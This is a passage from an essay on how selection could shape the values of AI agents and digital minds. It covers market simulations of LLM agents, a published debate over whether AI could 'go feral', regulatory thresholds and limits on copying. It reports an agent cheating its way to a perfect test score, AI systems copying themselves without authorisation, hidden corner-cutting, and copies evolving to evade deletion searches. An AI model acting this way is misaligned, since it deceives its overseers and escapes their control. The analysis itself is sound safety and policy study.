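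After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. This continued for ten generations. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored higher than those on GPT-4o. The Claude agents scored higher still when they could spend resources to punish others, but results varied between runs of the same model.

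The agents knew that only the best half would survive, so they could adapt their strategies on purpose. The strategies could also have changed because of how the new agents rewrote them rather than because of selection.

#### Selection between different models

Newer experiments have compared models that already behave differently. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to a common target, and everyone risked losing out if the group missed it. When the population was a single group, selection favored Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least. Groups reached the target less often under this selection than when the researchers picked models at random.

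In a small group, a player can get ahead by holding its neighbors back, because selection depends on relative success. In groups of at least seven or eight agents, and at moderate or high risk, selection favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead. The pattern did not hold under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models. If the pattern applies more widely, a market with only a few large lineages could favor values that harm everyone, including the winning lineage.

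Selection may also never settle on one winner. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each choose an AI model and a general attitude for their assistants. Over 2,000 generations, users imitate others who are more successful. With moderate selection and occasional random changes, the population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix of these choices.

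Cooperation can also evolve in much simpler systems. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), programs that copy themselves arise from random bytes and evolve to cooperate, even though they can steal energy from one another.

Agents with the same values can behave differently under different kinds of competition. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions under moderate pressure to survive. When all the agents survived but had to compete for mates, the attacks stopped. The agents had no instructions about how to behave, so both patterns came from what the models had learned in training.

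#### A market that nobody told the agents about

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) prevented agents from adapting on purpose. The twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. They answered arithmetic questions that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. They had no memory, received no feedback, and didn't know they were in a market.

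Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. A model wrote the new agent's instructions by revising those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The researchers ran each market ten times for 25 rounds, along with a comparison in which they replaced two agents at random each round.

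| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that wrote less also reasoned less and so made more mistakes, even though the market never rewarded wrong answers. Across all the agents, accuracy and token count had a correlation of 0.82.

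Accuracy also rose in the random comparison. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance, but rewriting the instructions may tend to make agents more careful even without selection. Selection still had a clear effect, since final accuracy in both markets differed from the comparison by more than chance would likely explain.

The experiment gives some support to both Cowen and Hendrycks. Customers who paid for correct answers got accurate agents, but when the market charged for something else, a harmful trait spread that nobody had asked for and no agent had planned. Similarly, a firm that rewards its digital accountants for quick work could spread carelessness about the law if checking the law takes time.

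Selection could also spread values that have nothing to do with the work. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, every agent at the end descended from a single one of the original twenty. Pilgrim and colleagues were studying arithmetic and did not test for values, but if that agent's instructions had also included an unusual attitude to animals, its descendants could have inherited it as long as the rewriting left it in.

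## Who controls copying, and whether selection could be stopped

Pilgrim and colleagues set the rules of selection in their simulated markets. A firm has the same kind of power over a digital accountant that runs only on the firm's machines. The firm would lose that power if the accountant could use its own earnings to rent a server and start a copy of itself there.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished these two situations in an April 2026 PNAS paper on "evolvable AI". According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, people set the standards and control reproduction in a "breeder" scenario, while in an "ecosystem" scenario selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. For digital minds, breeder selection on values therefore means that people or institutions decide which minds to copy, while ecosystem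 selection means that minds spread by their own success, without anyone deciding.

Tierra, a small example of ecosystem selection, is a sealed-off computer world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet* that such worlds produce parasites, deception and arms races much as nature does. But AI companies still decide which of their models to copy, so selection among today's AI agents is nearly all breeder selection.

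### Breeding is still selection

In their 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals. They count a species as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders decide which dogs have puppies, so they could breed many dogs to be meek and obedient. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed freely have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich think AI systems would have to do something similar before natural selection made them selfish.

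Biologists don't all accept this test. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) argues that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control, and that no earlier definition reliably separates them from other species. But we can ask who decides which minds to copy without settling what domestication is.

Breeding meets Lewontin's conditions just as well as predation by birds on green beetles does. In the Price equation, only the number of copies a mind leaves matters, but the reason it is copied affects the direction of selection. Darwin remarked that breeders can act only on traits they can see, and a firm that copies digital accountants has the same limitation. Its choices favor the values that show in an accountant's work and that its customers like.

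A value that everybody dislikes can still spread if it comes with something they want. Suppose half of the accountants quietly cut corners, which lets them finish 20% more tax returns. The firm copies accountants in proportion to the returns they finish, but never copies one that it catches cutting corners. If it catches one in ten, the corner-cutters leave 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 copies for every copy that the honest accountants leave, so cutting corners has an 8% selection advantage even though the firm opposes it. Selection would favor honesty only if the firm caught more than one in six. The firm could do better by refusing to copy any accountant from a lineage in which it had caught a corner-cutter.

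People may also select for dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible, and that some dog breeds are a danger even to their owners. Such systems would count as domesticated, because people would still control their reproduction.

Competition between companies might also make breeders careless. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security, the legal settlements helped bankrupt it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't easily list the ways it might fail, and that its engineers don't understand its inner workings. Plant breeders were in a similar position before modern genetics, and their potatoes sometimes turned out poisonous.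 Still, Boudry and Friederich see no reason why selection under these conditions should favor selfishness in particular.

That is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't rule out the spread of other bad traits. An airline's customers hear about a crash the same day, but the firm's customers may never learn that its accountants cut corners. An accountant that cuts corners doesn't need to be selfish, since it might sincerely want to help as many clients as possible.

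### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry responded to the paper on evolvable AI in the essay about brooms. A version of the essay appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and a condensed version became a commentary in PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote the original paper, replied in PNAS on 2 July. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they call for immediate regulation. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much protection breeding offers until then.

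One dispute is whether selecting AI systems for intelligence makes them harder to control. Farmers bred sheep for wool and cows for milk, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Companies select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape or deceive the people in charge of it, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He thinks a wish to dominate can come only from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

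The comparison with chess is weaker for agents that do many kinds of work. A chess program has become better only at choosing chess moves. If a firm selects digital accountants for their skill in finding records on unfamiliar computer systems, an accountant trying to escape could use the same skill. The skill makes any wish to escape more dangerous, though it doesn't create one.

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls copying centrally, which they think makes it more like ecology than farming. Thousands of users and competitors modify open-weight models and choose among the versions. A company might select for obedience, while a social network selects for whatever keeps people scrolling and criminals select for whatever gets past a filter. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops had thousands of independent breeders too, and that breeders with different tastes make it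 less likely that all AI systems will end up alike. If criminals breed harmful AI, he blames their intentions rather than blind evolution.

Boudry is probably right about the term, but the population's values can get worse under either description. For example, a spammer who copies whichever agent gets past the filters is breeding agents for evasion.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want*, accepts this risk but says it is normal in breeding, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

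Copying makes rare failures a bigger problem than they were for dog breeders. Suppose a digital accountant does something disastrous in one out of a million cases. A firm that tests it on 10,000 cases has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If the firm then runs a million copies that each handle 100 cases a day, the failure happens about 100 times a day.

Müller and colleagues write that AI systems that deceive people gain power over them, and could use that power to acquire further abilities, including reproduction with inherited variation. They say it makes no difference whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wings imitate something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes become more common when the imitation works. A language model in use gets no such benefit, because its spread doesn't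 depend on whether it fools the person it is talking to. When companies notice deception, they train it out of the next version.

This is convincing for a conversation that leaves no trace, but less so where people copy the agents that seem to do best. The firm's corner-cutting accountants leave more copies because the firm doesn't find them out, which is the same advantage the moth has. Boudry could still say that nobody has shown such a trait building up over many generations, and Müller and colleagues don't present an example.

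The original paper by Müller and colleagues describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which of its agents have offspring. But the agent that cheated its way to a perfect score showed that people who set a test don't fully control what it rewards. Müller and colleagues add in their reply that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without authorisation. They don't attribute this to evolution, but they think it opens the way to ecosystem selection.

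Müller and colleagues' most general argument is the precautionary principle. As set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration, it holds that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against it. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they want policy to assume the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by going without a technology. He says opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, led to tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. But he allows that a truly catastrophic and irreversible risk might deserve special treatment, and he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Both sides therefore support the measure that bears most directly on ecosystem selection.

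They also argued over a comparison with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people had known the routes by which such a virus could reach them and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed all the routes in advance, for viruses or for AI.

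### Limits that let a few copies through

An incomplete limit on copying favors the digital minds that get around it, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose a million copies of an accountant are running on machines without permission, and 100 of them have a trait that hides them from searches. The authorities search the network and delete 99% of the other copies. The survivors multiply back to a million in the same proportions, and the authorities repeat the search.

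| Searches so far | Hidden type's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 99% |

If each search deleted only half of the ordinary copies, the hidden type would need about 20 searches to reach 99%. A stricter limit therefore selects more strongly for evasion, unless it catches everything. For this reason, the original paper calls for human control over AI reproduction to be central and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

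The argument works only if copies differ in how well they hide and pass that difference on to their own copies. If all million copies were identical and a search could find any of them, there would be no hidden type for the searches to favor. Error checking makes such differences rarer, but a mind that can redesign itself could add them on purpose. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* says that a language model might work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find code that provides them. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

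Boudry accepts that self-copying AI would be very hard to stamp out once it was loose, and he expects someone to release it one day, by accident or on purpose. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, like the one between hackers who design new computer viruses and defenders who update their software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. In a comment below the essay, he calls viruses and worms a natural experiment that has been running since the 1980s, and says they constantly mutate.

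That description is hard to reconcile with his and Friederich's own view that most computer viruses have no source of mutations. Viruses change mostly because people rewrite them. Their history is therefore good evidence that defenders can contain self-copying software that people design, but weaker evidence about software that can redesign itself. Unlike a virus, a digital mind could also pay for its machines by working, and its customers might not want anyone to delete it.

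On the other hand, a capable mind needs far more computing power than a computer virus. One of Boudry's readers points out that every processor belongs to somebody who wants to use it for something else, and a mind that stole enough processors to improve itself would be hard to overlook. Another reader notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. Escaped digital minds would likewise start with the values people gave them, and would keep those values as long as they copied themselves exactly.

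Boudry also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that escaped AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research are less reassuring. They point out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and that AI systems and people need some of the same resources. A lineage that copied itself efficiently enough would eventually use resources that people depend on, even if it had no hostility toward people.

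### Deciding when a system can evolve

A regulator who wanted to prevent ecosystem selection would need to know when it was about to start. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but too vague to enforce. They propose that regulators check AI systems for five properties.

| Property | A digital accountant that has it |
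|---|---|
| It can start new copies or sessions | It opens a second session when work piles up |
| Changes to it persist | Its notes and instructions carry over to later versions |
| It has a source of variation | It rewrites its own instructions |
| Something selects among versions | Clients keep the most profitable ones |
| It can act on the outside world | It has a web browser and a cloud account |

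An ordinary business agent could have most of these, so Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether the properties together form a working evolutionary loop, in which changes persist, affect which versions survive, and pass to the next ones. Before releasing an important system, the developer would have to show that the system can't acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. The developer would also digitally sign each version, so that it could later withdraw that version's permission to run, and would test in advance that the system shuts down when told to.

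These conditions are mostly yes-or-no. In their letter, Rana and Singh don't specify how much variation is too much or how strong selection pressure must be to count. But they would also require developers to record every lineage, including changes to instructions, memories, tools and extra training. If the records also included how many copies each version left and how the copies' behaviour differed from the original's, a regulator could calculate both terms of the Price equation and see whether a trait was spreading through selection or retraining.

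### Limits on copies and their votes

A society might also limit copying by digital minds that have rights. Bostrom warns that a state would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew, if it promised every emulation a minimum income and let emulations copy themselves freely. Suppose a country of ten million people shares $100 billion a year equally, or $10,000 each. If one digital mind entitled to an equal share copied itself, and the number of copies doubled 24 times, there would be 16.8 million of them and each share would fall to about $3,700. After 30 doublings each share would be about $92, which might be enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a person.

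Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging possible limits on copying by asking whether we would accept them for people. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict how many babies people could make. They might issue a fixed number of permits, or require parents, before creating a child, to deposit enough money to meet its needs.

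Such rules would affect population size more than selection within the population. If a government sold a fixed number of permits to the highest bidders, the highest-earning lineages would buy them, and the values of those lineages would spread almost as if there were no limit. A required deposit would favor minds that earn well and save. Selection would stop only if the rules gave every mind the same expected number of copies, for example by allowing each one a single replacement when it shut down.

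Copies could also swing elections. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that copies itself might have to share its vote with the copies, so that a mind and its 999 copies would each have a thousandth of a vote. That would remove the political reward for copying but not the economic one. The rule would become harder to defend as the copies diverged, since after 20 years in different jobs they might agree about little.

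Even with such rules, digital minds might eventually be numerous and capable enough to change them. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds that live well, support the rules, and design their successors to support them too. If those minds controlled copying, selection would tend to preserve the arrangement. It is less clear whether it would be right to design minds to consent to the rules. Parents teach their children values, but many people would object to genetically engineering children to be loyal to existing institutions.

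### Bostrom's singleton

Limits in one country may do little if other countries have none. Bostrom describes two scenarios in which competition removes either consciousness or everything that makes life enjoyable. He doesn't claim to know whether evolution is heading that way by default, but if it is, he thinks the only way to avoid disaster in the long run is a singleton. A singleton is a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top, such as a world government.

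Bostrom wants a singleton to change which traits lead to more copies. It wouldn't have to forbid copying to do this. If the accountant that earns $22 an hour and costs $20 to run rested for one hour in ten, it would earn $19.80 an hour on average and lose money. A subsidy of $2.20 an hour would raise its income to that of accountants that never rest, and selection would no longer work against its taste for leisure.

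If only one country paid the subsidy, other countries could spend the same money on more machines. Those countries' accountants would make up a growing share of the world's total, and the taste for leisure would become rare despite the subsidy. A singleton could pay the subsidy everywhere, so no lineage would gain by moving abroad.

Someone would still have to decide which traits to subsidize, which makes a singleton a very powerful breeder. Hanson's point about governments applies to it, since selection would favor minds that were good at gaining influence over whoever set the subsidies.

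### Holding values fixed

A singleton whose own values changed every century would not protect any particular value for long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could solve this problem. They claim that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. In *What is lock-in*, Riedel calls values "locked in" when an AGI singleton holds them and they don't change over time.

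Storing a statement of values is the easy part. Suppose an institution keeps copies at several sites, each with a 1% chance per year of losing or damaging its copy. A checksum reveals the damaged copies, which the institution replaces once a year from a good one. It loses the text only if every copy fails in the same year.

| Number of sites | Average time until all copies fail in one year |
|---|---|
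| 1 | 100 years |
| 2 | 10,000 years |
| 3 | 1 million years |
| 6 | 1 trillion years |

The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently. A world war could destroy all of them at once, and somebody with access to every site could change every copy. So the main threats are worldwide catastrophes and deliberate action, and more sites would help only if no single disaster or person could reach them all.

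Later readers might interpret an institution's rules differently even if the wording never changes. For example, a rule to protect animals doesn't settle whether an emulated dog is an animal. Human institutions have this problem with their founding documents, because the people who wrote them are usually dead by the time hard cases arise. A digital institution could store its founders' minds along with the text. For each hard case, it could start a fresh copy of a founder, explain the case, and delete the copy afterwards, so that the stored founder's views never changed.

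It could treat its officials the same way. Past institutions have changed because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their leaders, and new technologies or social changes that favored different values. According to *Weak point in "most important century"*, anyone who wanted stability in a largely digital society could keep several copies of anything important and use them to undo any change. For example, if a digital judge became more lenient, the institution could restore the judge from an earlier copy.

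This would stop selection on the institution's values, because it would have no rivals and its officials would never differ for long. It could also stop selection on everyone else's values if its aims included controlling who made copies. If it cared only about keeping the peace, it might preserve its own aims for a million years while selection transformed the values of everyone it governed.

### Whether stopping evolution is possible or wise

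Hanson considers stopping evolution the only way to prevent a future in which our descendants value having descendants above all else, but he doesn't recommend it. In *On Evolved Values*, he gives three objections. Stopping evolution would require a strong government over all of civilization. It would work only until that civilization met expanding aliens, who would not have stopped evolving. And because the universe keeps changing, a civilization that refused to change with it might slowly decline, keeping its old values but losing influence.

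Bostrom agrees that stopping selection would require a single power, and disagrees with Hanson mainly about whether the result would be worth it. Hanson has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be strange. Bostrom is thinking of the descendants in his two scenarios, which might make almost any government seem preferable.

Meeting aliens would end the singleton's monopoly on power. It could prepare by expanding and building defences, but it would then have to devote some of its resources to whatever wins conflicts, as in any other competition. This limits how long a singleton could hold off selection, though that could still be a very long time if the nearest aliens are far away.

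The danger of rot depends on what the institution fixes. If it fixed its values but let its science and technology advance, it could adapt to new conditions, much as an accountant retrains when tax laws change. But learning can change values as well as skills, so the institution would have to keep checking its minds against the old files, and might reject useful discoveries because of their side effects. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, predicts that progress will eventually slow down as there is less left to improve. Staying stable would then mean giving up less progress, and some government might be more tempted to try it. Even so, the post counts the idea of societies that stay stable for billions of years among the weakest points of the blog's own argument, and describes the blog's main treatment of the subject as hand-wavy.

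Another worry is that the method might preserve bad values. A dictator could use the same backups and restored officials as a democracy, and a government that had fixed its values in 1750 might still be enforcing slavery. Finnveden and colleagues claim that a wide variety of values could last, which must include cruel ones. They discuss whether stable institutions would be good separately from whether they are possible.

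One compromise would be to fix only a few rules, such as limits on copying and a ban on seizing control, and leave everything else open to argument. People could still discover that they had been wrong about slavery or animals. But selection could also change any value left open, if minds that held it left fewer copies. The institution would have to make sure people changed their values because of good arguments and not because one side had more copies, and it is hard to see how a short list of rules could do that.

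### Agreement among many powers

Several independent powers might hold off selection without a singleton if they all agreed to limit copying. They would have good reason to agree, rather than risk everything in a race, if each could do nearly as well by sharing as by winning. Shulman and Bostrom observe that digital minds could make the world so rich that people might get over 90% of what they want from 0.01% of its resources, with the rest going to digital minds.

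But each power might do better still by cheating. Suppose 100 powers with equal numbers of machines agree not to build any more, and one of them secretly doubles its stock every year. After one year it has 2% of all the machines. After seven years it has more than the other 99 combined, and its digital minds outnumber theirs. If it doubled its stock every month, it would have about 98% after a single year.

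So the powers would have to inspect one another often enough to catch cheating while it was still small, and be willing to act when they did. Shulman's joint inspection teams are one way to do this. It would be easier to count machines than copies, because anyone can duplicate a file in minutes but a data centre takes time to build and uses a lot of electricity. But counting machines wouldn't reveal that a power had found a way to run twice as many minds on them.

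The agreement would also have to last, because selection would resume if it collapsed, as happened in Lo and Zhao's simulations once human controls ended. A treaty that no member could leave or defy would come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if its members didn't call it a government. If members could leave, the treaty would hold off selection only while each of them expected leaving to do it more harm than good.
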